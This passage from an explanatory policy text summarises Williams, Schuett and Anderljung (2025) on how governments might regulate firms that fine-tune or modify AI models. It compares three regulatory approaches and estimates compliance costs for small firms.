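In both economic models, a deploying firm can only make an AI model safer. In practice, it can also remove safeguards, sometimes by accident. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safety training. Removing safeguards deliberately can be cheap, and fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the cost of training the original model.

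A floor on the provider alone may therefore not protect the people who use the finished product. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with firms that modify models, a group in which they include firms that add tools or other software around a model:

| Approach | What it asks of small firms | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the firms directly | Register, document changes and show that the risks are acceptable | Some firms may leave the market or ignore the rules, and regulators have many more companies to check |
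| Make providers guard against risky changes | Few legal duties, but possible identity checks, monitoring and limits on changes | Providers can't foresee every change, may ban useful ones, and have little control over open models |
| Rely on guidance and existing liability law | Take reasonable care and, ideally, follow the guidance | Firms may ignore the guidance, and victims may struggle to prove who was at fault |

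The first approach puts the heaviest burden on small firms, because much of the cost doesn't depend on a firm's size. Suppose registration and documentation take two weeks of an engineer's time. At $300,000 a year, that costs about $11,500, or 0.14% of revenue for a firm with $8 million in revenue. If the firm also needs six months of testing and analysis to show that its changes are safe, that costs another $150,000, or almost 1.9% of revenue. For a firm with $800 million in revenue, the two costs together would be about 0.02%.

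The second approach spares small firms most of the paperwork but leaves them more dependent on the provider. A provider that is responsible for its customers' changes to the model may forbid fine-tuning. It may also store more of its customers' conversations to look for misuse, which a firm handling medical or financial records might not be able to accept.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining the approaches in stages. Governments would first publish voluntary guidance for providers and for firms that modify models, and require providers to consider likely modifications when assessing a model's risks. They would add rules for the modifying firms only if harm continued. This order avoids the situation that worries Laufer and colleagues, in which only the deploying firms must meet a minimum safety standard.

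Any later rules would cover few firms. They would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the firm had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think its changes could create unacceptable risks. Such reasons might include a warning from the provider, a large increase in the model's ability to do dangerous tasks, or the use of a lot of computing power. These firms would have to register and show either that their changes were safe enough or that they had dealt with the added risk.

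The software firm with the booking assistant would probably be exempt, which would save it money but not reduce its refund errors. The conditions could also miss a firm that weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ordinary customer conversations. A firm without a safety engineer may have no reason to suspect this has happened unless the provider has warned it.
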